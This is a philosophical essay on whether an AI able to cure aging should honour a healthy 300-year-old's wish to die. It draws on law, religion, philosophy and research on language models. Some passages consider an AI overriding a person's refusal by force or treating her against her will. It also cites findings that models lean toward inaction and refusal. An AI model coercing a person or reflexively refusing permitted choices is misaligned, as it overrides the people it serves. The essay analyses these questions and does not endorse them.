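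In *The Rationality of Suicide and the Meaningfulness of Life* (2022), Michael Cholbi argues that a person can also have reason to die if they see no point in investing their effort and choices in the future they expect. Someone might be comfortable and still feel this way, so wellbeing alone may not capture this reason. Cholbi rejects Albert Camus's view that every human life is equally meaningless, because it implies that Nelson Mandela had the same kind of reason to die as Sisyphus, who must push a rock uphill forever. Cholbi thinks meaning varies between people and over a lifetime, so his argument avoids the flaw of the biased ideal self, whose reason for death would apply to almost everyone.

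Cholbi also observes that suicide usually changes only the timing of a person's death, because they would die anyway. For people whom age and disease can't kill, suicide would be a choice to die at all. Mara is close to this position, though an accident would probably kill her eventually. Her decision is much larger than that of someone with a month to live, but it can still be rational.

Brandt thinks that if a decision to die is rational, others have an obligation to help. But he thinks many suicides that look rational, such as those that follow a loss of status or money, are shortsighted.

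### When does a wish to die count as evidence against itself?

Brandt wrote that depression can "primitivize one's intellectual processes". A depressed person may misjudge how likely things are to improve and give too much weight to their current feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports estimates that suicide is at least 20 times as common among people with clinical depression as in the general population. Some suicidal people also fail to grasp that death is final, or have fantasies about its effect on others.

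An AI would be right to treat a request to die as a warning sign that illness may be distorting the person's judgment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have such an illness and 20 of them ask to die, as do 9 of the other 900. A request then raises the chance that a person has the illness from 10 percent to 69 percent (20 of 29).

But suppose the AI has a test that detects 90 percent of these illnesses and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of people without one. The test would find no illness in about 10 of the 29 people who asked, and only 2 of those 10 would be ill. A negative result would therefore lower a person's chance of being ill from 69 percent to about 20 percent.

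If the AI counts anyone who asks to die as ill, this becomes the circular reasoning described earlier. All 29 would then be ill by definition, and neither a test result nor ten years of sound reasoning from Mara could change that.

One way to check for this is to ask the AI, before it examines Mara, what finding would convince it that her request was rational. If it can't name one, there is no point in examining her.

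A less obvious circularity can arise when designers choose how to idealize someone. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several methods, including giving the person all relevant information, removing their biases, and letting representatives of different perspectives argue or vote. Designers who are sure that nobody should want to die could keep trying methods until one gave the answer they wanted. If each method had a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding that Mara would choose to live, 20 independent tries would have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one such result. Yudkowsky calls this kind of selection gerrymandering. He would allow designers about three tries and would be extremely reluctant to allow sixteen.

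Philosophers disagree about whether intuition can fairly overrule the tests for rationality. Pilpel and Amsel describe a woman whose suicide meets demanding conditions but would strike many people as "a bad mistake". They conclude that the conditions fail by allowing suicides that seem unacceptable. *What is Wrong with "What is Wrong with Rational Suicide"* rejects this conclusion. A case like hers is useful if it leads us to a condition we had overlooked, such as whether she had imagined recovering. If we can't find one and still call her irrational, we are basing that judgment only on our disapproval.

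The standard could also be set too low. *The concept of rational suicide* observes that supporters tend to equate a rational suicide with one that the person was competent to choose, but a competent person can still choose badly. Mara's competence might be enough to give her the right to decide, but it wouldn't show that an ideal version of her would agree with the decision.

### What would the AI have to find?

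For idealization to support Mara's death, the AI would need to establish four things:

1. Her wish doesn't depend on a false belief, a distorted view of her prospects, or an illness that impairs her judgment.
2. It would survive an accurate and vivid understanding of the best lives open to her, including any that would change her in ways she would accept.
3. A better-informed Mara would advise her to die because of what the actual Mara cares about, and not because her life looks poor beside the advisor's.
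4. The advice is the same for every reasonable way of idealizing her, and from different points in her life.

The AI should first test its method on clearer cases. A method that recommended death for a teenager after a bad week, or for Mara's contented neighbor, would be too permissive. A method that recommended life even for someone in agony whom nobody could help probably couldn't support any request to die.

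The fourth finding may be the hardest to make. Some idealized versions of Mara might recommend dying now while others recommended living another century, and neither group would be making a mistake. One reply to Gwern's summary of Sobel suggests that the two lives may then be impossible to rank. In that case, idealization would give the AI no reason to prefer the other life to the one Mara chose.

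Small doubts also add up. If the AI were 95 percent sure of each of the four findings, and the possible errors were independent, it would be only 81 percent sure of all four. It would need to be about 98 percent sure of each to pass the earlier threshold of 91 percent. But at 81 percent, there is at most a 19 percent chance that the ideal Mara would advise her to live. The AI might still refuse because a mistaken death is so much worse than a mistaken refusal, but it couldn't honestly tell Mara that she would want it to refuse if she knew better.

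## If all suffering could be cured, what case for dying would remain?

People who defend assisted dying usually rely on at least one of three arguments:

- death can end suffering that nothing else will relieve
- people should control their own lives, including how their lives end
- a life can be complete, so that more of it would add nothing or even spoil it.

If an AI could cure every illness and relieve every pain, nobody would have to die to stop suffering. The first argument would no longer apply, and Mara would have to rely on the other two.

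These arguments are hard to separate today. *Short Essays on Life and Death* defends the right to live for exactly as long as one wants, and opposes a society of "obligate immortals" who are unable to die. It suggests that people who stayed healthy indefinitely might choose to die once they had finished their projects. But it also suggests that elderly people who choose to die now might choose differently if society could offer them a healthy and dignified life, a doubt that a universal cure would remove.

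### Suffering that nothing can relieve

To get medical assistance in dying in Canada, a person must have a "grievous and irremediable" medical condition. Under the Criminal Code, this means a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability; an advanced and irreversible decline in what the person can do; and lasting suffering that the person finds intolerable and that cannot be relieved "under conditions that they consider acceptable".

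Under Dutch euthanasia law, a doctor must be convinced that the patient's suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improvement, and doctor and patient must agree that there is no reasonable alternative. The law has no list of qualifying medical conditions.

The two laws differ most when a patient refuses a treatment that might work. In Canada, someone who turns down another round of chemotherapy can still qualify, because the patient decides which kinds of relief are acceptable. A person who is not close to death must seriously consider the available treatments but doesn't have to accept them. In the Netherlands, the doctor has more say. In a 1994 case about a woman with no physical illness, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that suffering is in principle not hopeless if the patient has freely refused a realistic alternative. Dutch doctors therefore weigh how likely a treatment is to help,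 how long it would take and how hard it would be on the patient. A patient can reasonably refuse years of grueling treatment with poor odds, but would find it much harder to justify refusing a pill that works overnight.

If every treatment were like that pill, hardly anyone could qualify under either law, even if Parliament repealed neither.

Canada's dispute over assisted dying for mental illness shows how much depends on predicting who will recover. Some people with severe mental illness get better after many treatments have failed, and clinicians can't reliably tell in advance who they will be. In 2021 Canada excluded people whose only condition is a mental illness. The exclusion was supposed to last two years, but Parliament extended it twice. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended making it indefinite, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ottawa should ‘indefinitely exclude’ people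 with mental illness from MAID* (2026). In *Dissenting Report*, Senators Moodie, Wallin and Wells (2026) objected that the committee's process was flawed and its evidence poor, and they wanted the Supreme Court to clarify the law instead. The government sided with the committee on October 7, according to Magennis and Carlson (2026) in *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion*.

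A superintelligence might predict recovery well enough to settle the medical part of this dispute. It would still need a rule for curable people who didn't want the cure.

### Completed life

The Dutch have argued for decades about old people who are not seriously ill but feel that their life is complete. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2023), which explains a bill before the Dutch lower house, describes the case that set the present limit. A doctor helped Edward Brongersma, an 86-year-old former senator, to die. His friends and relatives were dead and he found his existence empty, but he had no illness that could explain his suffering. A district court accepted that the suffering was unbearable and hopeless. An appeals court convicted the doctor, reasoning that doctors have no medical expertise to judge suffering that doesn't mainly come from an illness, but it imposed no punishment.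 The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2002.

The bill would create a separate route that doesn't require suffering. Under the Tweede Kamer's *Voorstel van wet* (2023), a trained end-of-life counselor could help a person die if that person is at least 75 and the request is voluntary, well considered and lasting. The two would have to talk at least three times, with at least six months between the first and third conversations, and a second counselor would have to give an independent opinion.

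Mara, at 300 and after ten years of asking, could meet all of these conditions. Under existing law, she would always fail the requirement that there be no reasonable alternative, because an AI could offer her almost unlimited help. The bill instead requires the counselor and the person to be convinced that other help is not "wanted" (*gewenst*), a test Mara could pass.

#### Who feels this way?

The bill's sponsor, Anne-Marijke Podt, makes autonomy its core principle. But many of the people the bill describes also have problems an AI could help with, including failing health, dependence on others, loneliness and the loss of people they loved. Els van Wijngaarden, who wrote her doctoral thesis on the experience of completed life, described it as a tangle of being unable and unwilling to connect with life any longer. She found that this detachment causes constant inner tension, so "completed"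 may be a misleadingly peaceful word for it.

PERSPECTIEF, a government-commissioned study published in 2020, found that the wish to die grew stronger and weaker over time. The older people interviewed often associated a self-chosen death with self-determination. They wanted to talk about their wish but rarely did, because they didn't want to bother anyone or because others didn't understand. The researchers advised looking for ways to improve these people's lives, while accepting that some wishes to die have no solution.

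An expert committee concluded in 2016 that most people who consider their life complete have several ailments of old age and could qualify under the existing law. In questions to the government published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, members of one party cite 397 reported cases in a single year that involved several such ailments.

During the debate on the existing law, the health minister, Els Borst, recalled two people in their nineties who found every day an ordeal because everyone they used to enjoy talking to was dead. In Mara's world, most of those friends would still be alive. The Dutch research therefore can't show how many people would want to die if they had their health and their friends. It suggests the number would be much smaller than today, but gives no reason to think it would be zero.

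The bill has not become law. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag* (2025), a committee of the lower house asked, among other things, whether people can be prevented from coming to feel that their life is complete. The house was still waiting for the sponsor's answers in December 2025. A separate proposal would keep suffering as a condition but let people judge for themselves whether theirs is unbearable. Omroep Brabant's *Euthanasie-initiatief van Wim van Dijk (81) komt in de Tweede Kamer* (2026) reports that, after nearly 76,000 people signed it, the house agreed in September 2026 to consider it but has not set a date for a debate.

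### Is control over one's life enough?

The philosopher J. David Velleman thinks that autonomy alone can't justify a right to die. In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), he separates two principles that people tend to confuse. He accepts that we should generally defer to a person's judgment about what is good for them, but he rejects the claim that a person may end their life because it is no longer worth living for them.

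His argument runs as follows:

1. What is good for a person is what it would make sense to want for that person's sake.
2. So a person's good matters only if the person matters.
3. The person must then have a value of their own, which Velleman, following Kant, calls dignity. It is a value *in* the person and not a benefit *for* them.
4. Someone who dies to gain benefits or avoid harms trades away the person for the sake of things that matter only because of the person.

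Velleman compares this to slavery. People may not sell themselves into slavery, however good the price, because that would violate their own personhood. He also thinks people have no special authority to judge their own dignity. If Mara claimed to have no dignity, she couldn't also demand that the AI respect her decision, since her dignity is the reason for respecting it.

Velleman makes an exception for pain so bad that a person falls apart and can no longer pursue any goal except relief. The pain is then already destroying the person's dignity, and death may be justified. But a universal cure would prevent such pain, so this exception would disappear along with the argument from suffering.

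#### Replies to Velleman

The philosopher Frances Kamm accepts that being a person has great value, but thinks a bad enough life can outweigh it, so a person could "decline the honor of being a person". Velleman answers that dignity is not an honor someone can decline, and that it can't be measured on the same scale as pleasure and pain. Even if Kamm is right, her argument does little to help Mara, who is not in pain.

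Hershenov (2016) objects to basing dignity on being an autonomous person, because that view can't explain what we owe people who have lost the ability to reason. Suppose a scarce serum could either heal brain-damaged adults or turn healthy kittens into persons. Nearly everyone would give it to the adults, though neither group has the capacity said to confer dignity. If human life matters for some other reason, the case against Mara's death might be stronger or weaker than Velleman thinks.

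The comparison with slavery is also questionable, because a dead person, unlike a slave, is under nobody's control. An AI that kept Mara alive by force for centuries would be more like a slaveholder than one that let her die.

Mara's best reply may be that she isn't making the trade Velleman condemns. He objects to dying for one kind of reason, and he leaves open that a death could express respect for oneself. His argument would apply if Mara wanted to die because she was bored and thought more years would give her too little. It less clearly applies if she has finished what she set out to do and thinks an ending belongs to the life she made. Velleman would probably want to know whether she was really still complaining that she didn't get enough out of life.

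Even if Mara's reason is bad, Velleman doubts that this would entitle anyone to stop her by force. But he thinks it is wrong to help someone do something wrong, so an AI that followed his view would decline to help Mara die. It would need a further argument to justify stopping her.

#### Can an option be harmful?

In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman (1992) gives a different argument that would work even if nobody chose death by mistake. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who showed that having an option can make someone worse off. A night cashier who can open the safe is a target for robbers, and would be safer if he couldn't. Someone invited to dinner can accept or refuse, but can no longer miss the dinner without having refused.

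In the same way, a person who is offered death can no longer stay alive by default. Other people may start to see their survival as a choice and expect them to justify it. A sick person who depends on relatives might decide that dying is better than defending their existence every day, though they would have been happier without the offer. Velleman concludes that the law should at most permit doctors to help some patients die, without giving patients a right to that help.

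Much of this pressure comes from the burden of caring for someone, and in Mara's world her family would bear almost none. But pressure can also come from custom. If most people chose to die at around 400, as they do in Banks's Culture, a woman of 500 might repeatedly have to explain why she was still alive.

Velleman also thinks the harm depends on details that no general rule can capture, such as how a patient's family would react. An AI that knew everyone well might do better by judging each case separately. But it couldn't keep this secret for long, and once people knew it sometimes let someone die on request, they would all have the option. Refusing Mara, who raised the subject herself, would be a way to protect other people, and she could fairly ask why she should live another thousand years so that her neighbors never have to think about dying.

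### Could Mara run out of reasons to live?

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that a person could run out of reasons to live without being ill. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek about a 342-year-old woman whose body stopped aging at 42. She has become cold and indifferent, and she finally refuses the elixir that keeps her young.

Williams distinguished desires that depend on already being alive, such as wanting to eat, from "categorical" desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up is usually categorical. He thought that someone whose character stayed the same would eventually run out of things that mattered to them. If their character changed, the person living in that future might have aims that meant nothing to them now. He concluded that an endless life would be unbearable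 for anyone.

John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures are "self-exhausting", like climbing a mountain just to prove that one can, but others, such as music, good food, sex and prayer, can be enjoyed repeatedly as long as they are spread out and mixed with other things. Fischer pointed out that people change a great deal in an ordinary lifetime and still care about their future.

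Fischer's reply is convincing against the claim that everyone must get bored, but it doesn't show that nobody will. Mara might enjoy a concert every week without thinking that next week's concert is a reason to be alive. Her reason for dying could be sound, and the AI couldn't refute it by pointing to other 300-year-olds who are happy. The AI would have to find out whether anything still gave her a reason to go on, and whether she had tried things that might.

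#### Purpose in a solved world

A superintelligence could make this problem worse by doing everything better than people can. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers what people would live for in a world where nobody needed their effort. Besides losing paid work, they would have little practical reason to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their heads.

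Bostrom still finds several things that could make such a life good, including pleasure, rich experience and activities people do for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes, as players do in a game. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a robot that dropped it in would be no help. Other purposes come from relationships and traditions. If Mara's granddaughter wanted a song Mara had written herself, no AI could supply it.

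Bostrom also distinguishes feeling bored from living an uninteresting life. Technology could stop everyone from feeling bored, but a person who was fascinated forever by a blank wall would not have an interesting life. If an AI stopped Mara from feeling weary, that would not show that her reasons for weariness were wrong.

These ideas give the AI plenty to offer Mara, but a purpose only helps someone who cares about it, and she may have played enough games and written enough songs.

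### A cure that changes what Mara cares about

Suppose the AI finds nothing wrong with Mara's mood or reasoning. Her great passion was sculpture, and after two centuries she has made everything she wanted to make. The AI could end her weariness in an afternoon by giving her an equally strong passion for botany. No milder treatment would work. She understands the offer and refuses it.

If the AI counts this as a treatment, no one's weariness could meet the condition of being irremediable, because the AI could always rewrite what the person cares about. Under the Canadian wording, Mara could answer that the treatment isn't acceptable to her. Under the Dutch approach, the AI would have to decide whether the change was a reasonable alternative. The change would be quick, painless and certain to work, which would count in its favor.

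Those criteria suit treatments that leave a person's aims alone. If Mara had stopped caring about sculpture because of depression, treating the depression would restore a concern she had lost. She might refuse that treatment too, and a soft paternalist would check whether the illness was making her refuse. The passion for botany would instead make her content by replacing the concerns that her contentment was supposed to serve. This new enthusiasm would give the present Mara no more reason to live than a stranger's would.

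People do acquire new passions, usually by meeting something new and responding to it, and Fischer is right that they remain themselves. The AI could take Mara to a rainforest, introduce her to botanists and give her a garden, and whether she came to care would still depend on her existing character. If she still didn't care after several years, the AI would have good evidence that only a direct change to her mind would work. She might agree to one, perhaps as a trial that she could end. If she refused, she would be deciding who she is willing to become, and the AI's superior medical knowledge would not help it make that decision better than she could.

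### Refusing a treatment that always works

Mara might only tell the AI to stop treating her for aging, and then live out her remaining decades without ever asking to die.

In many countries, competent adults may already refuse life-saving treatment. Velleman accepts this, though he rejects a right to die. He reasons that people have a right not to be drugged, punctured or irradiated against their will, and that protecting this right gives some of them a way to end their lives. The philosopher Dan Brock had objected that the option of refusing treatment can burden patients just as much as the option of euthanasia. Velleman replies that we have to tolerate that harm because the alternative is to allow assault.

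This right doesn't depend on the treatment being unpleasant or unreliable. In 1979 an Ontario doctor gave a blood transfusion to Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car accident and carried a card refusing blood for religious reasons. The transfusion may well have saved her life. She sued for battery and won $20,000, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990. An AI that treated Mara by force could not defend itself by pointing out that the treatment worked.

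But refusing an easy treatment means something different from refusing a hard one. A patient who refuses chemotherapy may want to live and simply find the treatment too hard. If staying young takes one painless injection a year, Mara can hardly be refusing for that reason, so she must want to grow old, to die, or to be free of the AI's care. An AI that looked only at outcomes would see little difference between her refusal and a request for death. But to override her refusal, it would have to inject her by force about 1,400 times, which would matter a great deal to an AI that respected her body.

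The form of the treatment also matters.

| How the treatment works | What the AI must do if Mara refuses | Closest case today |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly injection | Stop giving it | Respecting a refusal of blood or dialysis |
| An implant that works continuously | Switch it off | Turning off a pacemaker at the patient's request |
| A permanent change to her cells | Undo the change, so that she ages again | None; it resembles giving a healthy person a disease |

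In the last case, a right to refuse treatment would not help Mara, because the treatment is already over. She would need the AI's active help to die. Designers who wanted people to keep the right to refuse would therefore have a reason to choose a treatment that needs renewing. It could renew automatically until someone objected. This would also address Velleman's worry, since nobody would have to decide every year to stay alive.

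Unlike a quick death, refusing treatment also leaves a great deal of time to reconsider. Suppose Mara starts with the body of a 20-year-old and her risk of dying doubles every eight years once treatment stops. Her risk of dying over the first decade would be about 1.1 percent, compared with 0.7 percent if treatment continued. If the AI could make her young again whenever she asked, letting her age for ten years would shorten her expected life by about six years (0.4 percent of 1,400 years). Forcing treatment on her would impose ten years she might not want. The AI could therefore respect her refusal for that decade even if it was far from sure she was right.

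The risk grows quickly after that, to about 30 percent in the fifth decade. Old age could also damage Mara's memory and judgment until she no longer understood what she had refused. Before she stopped treatment, the AI could ask her what to do if that happened, including whether to treat dementia or pain without making her young again. If she later asked for her youth back, the AI could restore it the same day.

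## Who has authority over a life, and what would each answer tell an AI to do?

An AI that kept Mara young against her will would be claiming authority over her life. People have long disagreed about who has that authority. Many religious thinkers say it belongs to God, while liberals and libertarians say it belongs to the person whose life it is.

Someone who thinks that suicide is wrong still has to decide what others should do about it. They might accept any of these rules:

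- a ban on killing, which tells the AI not to end Mara's life
- a duty to rescue, which tells it to stop her if she tries to end her own life
- a duty to prolong life, which tells it to keep her young for as long as it can.

A lifeguard has a duty to rescue swimmers, but nobody expects the lifeguard to extend their lives by centuries. The classic texts on suicide are much clearer about killing than about prolonging life, probably because nobody could prolong life by much when they were written.

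### Lives that belong to God

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gives three arguments against suicide in *Whether it is lawful to kill oneself?*, an article in his *Summa Theologiae*:

1. Everything naturally loves itself and tries to stay in existence, so suicide goes against nature and against the love people owe themselves.
2. Each person is part of a community, so people who kill themselves injure it.
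3. Life is God's gift and stays in God's power. Someone who takes their own life wrongs God, as someone who kills another person's slave wrongs the slave's master.

Aquinas accepts that free will makes people masters of themselves in matters of this life, but he holds that God decides when they leave it. Following Aristotle, he also ranks death as the worst evil of this life, so he denies that misery can justify suicide. Prime Intellect, the AI in Roger Williams's novel, ranks death similarly.

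If God alone may decide when Mara dies, the AI has no more right to decide than she does. So the argument from God's gift forbids the AI to kill her, but doesn't show that it should keep her alive for as long as possible. The argument from community better supports forcing her to stay alive, since a community could ask the AI to protect its interests. But the community could also release her from her obligation to it, and it might lose little by her death if an AI did most of the community's work.

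John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), argues that people are God's workmanship and therefore God's property. They may not destroy themselves, and when their own survival isn't at stake, they should preserve the rest of mankind as much as they can. In Locke's time this might have meant pulling a neighbor out of a river. An AI with this duty that could add 1,400 years to everybody's life would act at the top of the ladder of intervention.

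Hume argues in *Of Suicide* that even religious people should regard suicide as permissible. If it were wrong to interfere with God's control over when people die, he says, saving a life would be as wrong as ending one, and even turning aside a falling stone would defy God. An AI that cures aging interferes far more than that. After it had postponed Mara's death by two centuries, its designers could hardly object that she was taking God's place by choosing when to die.

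A believer can fairly answer that God, as the owner of our lives, may welcome efforts to save them and forbid ending them. But this answer depends on knowing what God wants, which we can't infer from ownership alone.

Hume also rejects the argument from community. He thinks a person who dies does society no harm and only stops doing it good, and that nobody has to do society a small good when doing so would greatly harm them. He is less convincing when he adds that nobody ever threw away a life worth keeping. Many people who survive a sudden crisis are glad they did, so his essay is a poor guide to how an AI should treat a first request.

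### Duties that nobody else may enforce

Immanuel Kant bases his argument on respect for persons. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he writes that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. He argues that someone who ends their own life to escape misery uses a person merely as a means to keep life tolerable until it ends. Velleman's argument about dignity develops this idea.

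Kant was less sure about unusual cases. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he left open whether a man with rabies does wrong if he kills himself to avoid harming others.

Kant also thinks that people may force one another to respect rights, but not to fulfill duties of virtue, which include duties to oneself. So even if Mara would be wrong to end her life, that alone would not entitle the AI to stop her. An AI that assumes it should prevent every wrong act would misapply Kant's view.

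### Treatment that people may refuse

The Catholic Church rejects suicide and euthanasia, but it doesn't teach that people must live as long as they can. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *Francisco de Vitoria* describes how Vitoria, a Spanish theologian who lectured on homicide in 1530, examined cases that seem to challenge Aquinas. They include a person who doesn't resist a lethal attack and one who gives up their bread to save somebody else. Such people may foresee their death without aiming at it. Catholic theologians came to apply similar reasoning to medicine, teaching that patients must accept ordinary treatment but may refuse extraordinary treatment.

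The Vatican's *Declaration on Euthanasia* (1980) says patients and doctors should judge whether a treatment is disproportionate by comparing its difficulty, risk and cost with its likely result, taking into account how much the patient can bear. It says that refusing a disproportionate treatment is not suicide and may simply be an acceptance of the human condition.

This test suits medicine that is painful, expensive or unreliable. A free, painless yearly injection that always kept Mara young would look ordinary by every criterion, so refusing it might count as suicide by omission.

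A Catholic could reply that the test is meant for illness and that aging isn't one. In *Spe Salvi* (2007), Pope Benedict XVI wrote that people want to postpone death for as long as possible, but that living forever would be monotonous and finally unbearable. His view resembles Bernard Williams's. But an AI couldn't use it to work out at what age the injection would stop being ordinary.

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, says that decisions about patients' treatment must stay with human beings. An AI that followed this would not decide on its own authority whether to grant Mara's request. Its designers would still have to choose which human decides when Mara and her doctor disagree.

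#### Jewish and Islamic law

Jewish law puts saving a life above almost every other commandment, including rest on the Sabbath. But in a story from the Talmud, students kept the dying Rabbi Judah the Prince alive by praying without stopping. His maid at first wanted them to succeed. After seeing how much he suffered, she threw a jar from the roof, the noise interrupted the prayers, and he died. Some later rabbis concluded that people may pray for the death of someone in agony. In the sixteenth century, Moses Isserles ruled that people may remove something that only delays a dying person's death, such as the sound of a woodcutter nearby.

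Israel's Dying Patient Act (2005) makes a similar distinction. Doctors may not switch off a ventilator, because it works continuously, but they may decide not to renew a treatment that comes in cycles. The law's drafters therefore proposed fitting ventilators with timers, so that ventilation would also need renewing. Mara's yearly injection already works this way, but an implant that ran continuously would not.

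These permissions apply to dying people, and Mara is healthy. Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi, thought others could even force a sick person to accept a remedy known to work.

The Quran compares saving one life to saving all of humanity, and Muslim scholars agree that Islam forbids suicide. They have disagreed more about whether sick people must accept treatment. In one hadith, a report about the life of Muhammad, he tells a woman who has seizures that he can pray for her or she can be patient and receive paradise, and she chooses patience. Many classical jurists considered treatment optional, partly because they couldn't be sure it would work. In 1992 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists, ruled that treatment is obligatory if going without it may lead to death.

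Another hadith encourages people to seek treatment because God has made a remedy for every disease except old age. If an AI cured old age, jurists would have to decide whether Muhammad was describing what medicine could do or setting a limit on what it should do.

In all three religions, the freedom to refuse treatment depends largely on the treatment being burdensome or uncertain, or on the patient already dying. None of these conditions would hold for a healthy woman offered a perfect treatment. The legal right that Georgette Malette relied on has no such limits, so it gives Mara more protection.

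### Lives that belong to the people who live them

Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." He thought others may try to persuade a person but may not compel them for their own good, apart from brief restraint in cases like the unsafe bridge.

Mill made an exception for selling oneself into slavery. Like Velleman, he thought nobody should be able to do it, in his case because freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up. Death, unlike slavery, leaves nobody under another's control, so although the exception might seem to count against Mara, it applies better to a promise never to die.

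The American philosopher Robert Nozick would allow such a promise. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he starts from rights much like Locke's but drops the idea that people belong to God. He holds that people may do anything to themselves, or let someone else do it, unless they have taken on an obligation to a third party. So the AI must not stop Mara, make her wait or treat her by force. But self-ownership gives her no claim to anyone's help, so the AI may decline to help her die.

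This view protects Mara less than it first appears to. Nozick thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. Suppose Mara, at 20, accepted free treatment in return for a promise to live for 1,000 years. At 300, she would apparently still have to keep that promise.

Nozick also limits what owners may do with things others need. The owner of the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever they like for water, because owning the waterhole must not leave others worse off than if nobody had owned it. Mara could argue that an AI that controls every means of dying is in the same position, since without the AI she would have died centuries ago. The AI could answer that it also gave her those centuries. If she is right, she has a claim to some means of dying, even though she has no general right to help.

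### What each view would tell an AI to do

The table assumes that Mara has passed every check on her judgment and has not promised to stay alive. The entries are inferences, since these thinkers wrote about people and not machines.

| View | Decline to help | Dissuade her | Alert others | Impose delay | Prevent her death by force | Treat her against her will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquinas and Catholic teaching | Must | Should | May | May | May | Disputed |
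| Jewish and Islamic law | Must | Must | Must | Must | Must | Disputed |
| Locke | Must | Must | Must | Must | Must | Probably must |
| Kant | Must | May | May | Must not | Must not | Must not |
| Hume | May | May | May | No reason to | No reason to | No reason to |
| Mill | May | May | May | Must not | Must not | Must not |
| Nozick | May | May | May | Must not | Must not | Must not |

None of these views obliges the AI to help Mara die. If it declined to help but never used force, it would satisfy every view in the table except those that include a duty to rescue. The views are harder to reconcile if she tries to end her life alone, because some require the AI to stop her and others forbid it.

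Who has to live by a rule also matters. In a society that followed Mill, a devout Catholic could still choose never to end her own life, but if an AI enforced Locke's rule, even people who didn't believe in God would have to obey it.

### How far do people disagree?

Surveys find a lot of support for assisted dying. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 34 percent of US adults think it is morally acceptable for patients to end their lives with a doctor's help, 29 percent don't consider it a moral issue, and 35 percent think it is wrong. Religious people often disagree with their religion's teaching on it. *Majorities across several religious groups say physician-assisted death is morally permissible* reports from the same survey that 44 percent of religiously affiliated Americans call it wrong and 54 percent do not.

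Support is also high in some European countries:

- **Britain:** Ipsos' *2 in 3 Britons support legalisation of assisted dying in principle* (2026) reports that 68 percent of adults would let doctors prescribe life-ending medication to terminally ill patients who meet certain conditions.
- **Italy:** 70 percent support euthanasia, according to Christian Daily's *Majority of Italians support euthanasia and assisted suicide, report says* (2026). Support for assisted suicide rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to more than half in 2026.

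The law varies more than these polls might suggest. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) listed four EU countries where doctors may carry out euthanasia (Belgium, Spain, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) and three that allow only assisted suicide (Germany, Italy and Austria).

Poll results also depend on the question. Rasmussen Reports' *Support for Doctor-Assisted Suicide Declines* describes an April 2026 poll that asked Americans about a law allowing voluntary euthanasia in their own state. Forty-seven percent were in favor, 32 percent against and 21 percent undecided. Gallup finds that most groups of Americans are somewhat more willing to let doctors end patients' lives painlessly than to let doctors help patients die by suicide. If an AI took its instructions from polls, a small change in wording could change those instructions.

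Public opinion also changes. Gallup found that 37 percent of Americans supported letting doctors end a patient's life painlessly in 1947, and 53 percent in 1973. At 300, Mara could have seen the majority opinion change several times.

Some people who think assisted dying is wrong would still let others choose it. In a YouGov (2026) survey of British adults, fewer than one in ten said they opposed it in principle but would support it in practice for people who want it. About one in five supported it in principle but opposed it in practice because they didn't think adequate laws were possible. An AI with much better safeguards might change the second group's minds, but those safeguards wouldn't remove the objection that life belongs to God.

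A government or an AI may also influence the opinions it later consults. BMJ Group's *Over half of doctors surveyed would consider assisted dying* reports that over half of doctors in an international survey would consider assisted dying for themselves if they had advanced cancer or Alzheimer's disease, but their answers varied with the law where they worked. Laws may influence doctors, or places with more sympathetic doctors may pass more permissive laws. If laws do influence opinion, an AI that had forbidden death for a century could not treat public approval as independent evidence that the ban was right.

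Most of these questions are about patients, often terminally ill ones. Someone who would help a terminally ill cancer patient die might still refuse a healthy woman with centuries ahead of her.

### Which side do language models take?

Researchers have tested language models on many moral questions, but their main results combine a wide range of topics and don't establish whether the models favor assisted dying. The results do show tendencies that could affect how a model responds to a request to die.

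*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas, including whether to allow medically assisted suicide. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models leaned more towards inaction than people did, and towards answering "no".

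A model that tends toward inaction might neither help Mara to die nor stop her. One that tends to answer "no" could be more erratic, because it might say "no" both when asked whether Mara may stop her treatment and when asked whether to treat her by force. Whether she lives would then depend on how the person asking worded the question.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), by Moore, Deshpande and Yang, found that chat models answered much less consistently on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. Across related questions, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17 percent more consistent. Overall, the models were at least as consistent as the people in the study.

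Models don't always stay neutral on issues that people disagree about. *IssueBench* (2025) had eight models write about 212 political issues without telling them which side to take. GPT-4o-mini was almost always neutral on the ethics of abortion, but the four models that the study compared with American voters all consistently opposed the death penalty. Both issues concern when it is permissible to end a life, so it would be risky to use either result to predict what a model would write about assisted dying.

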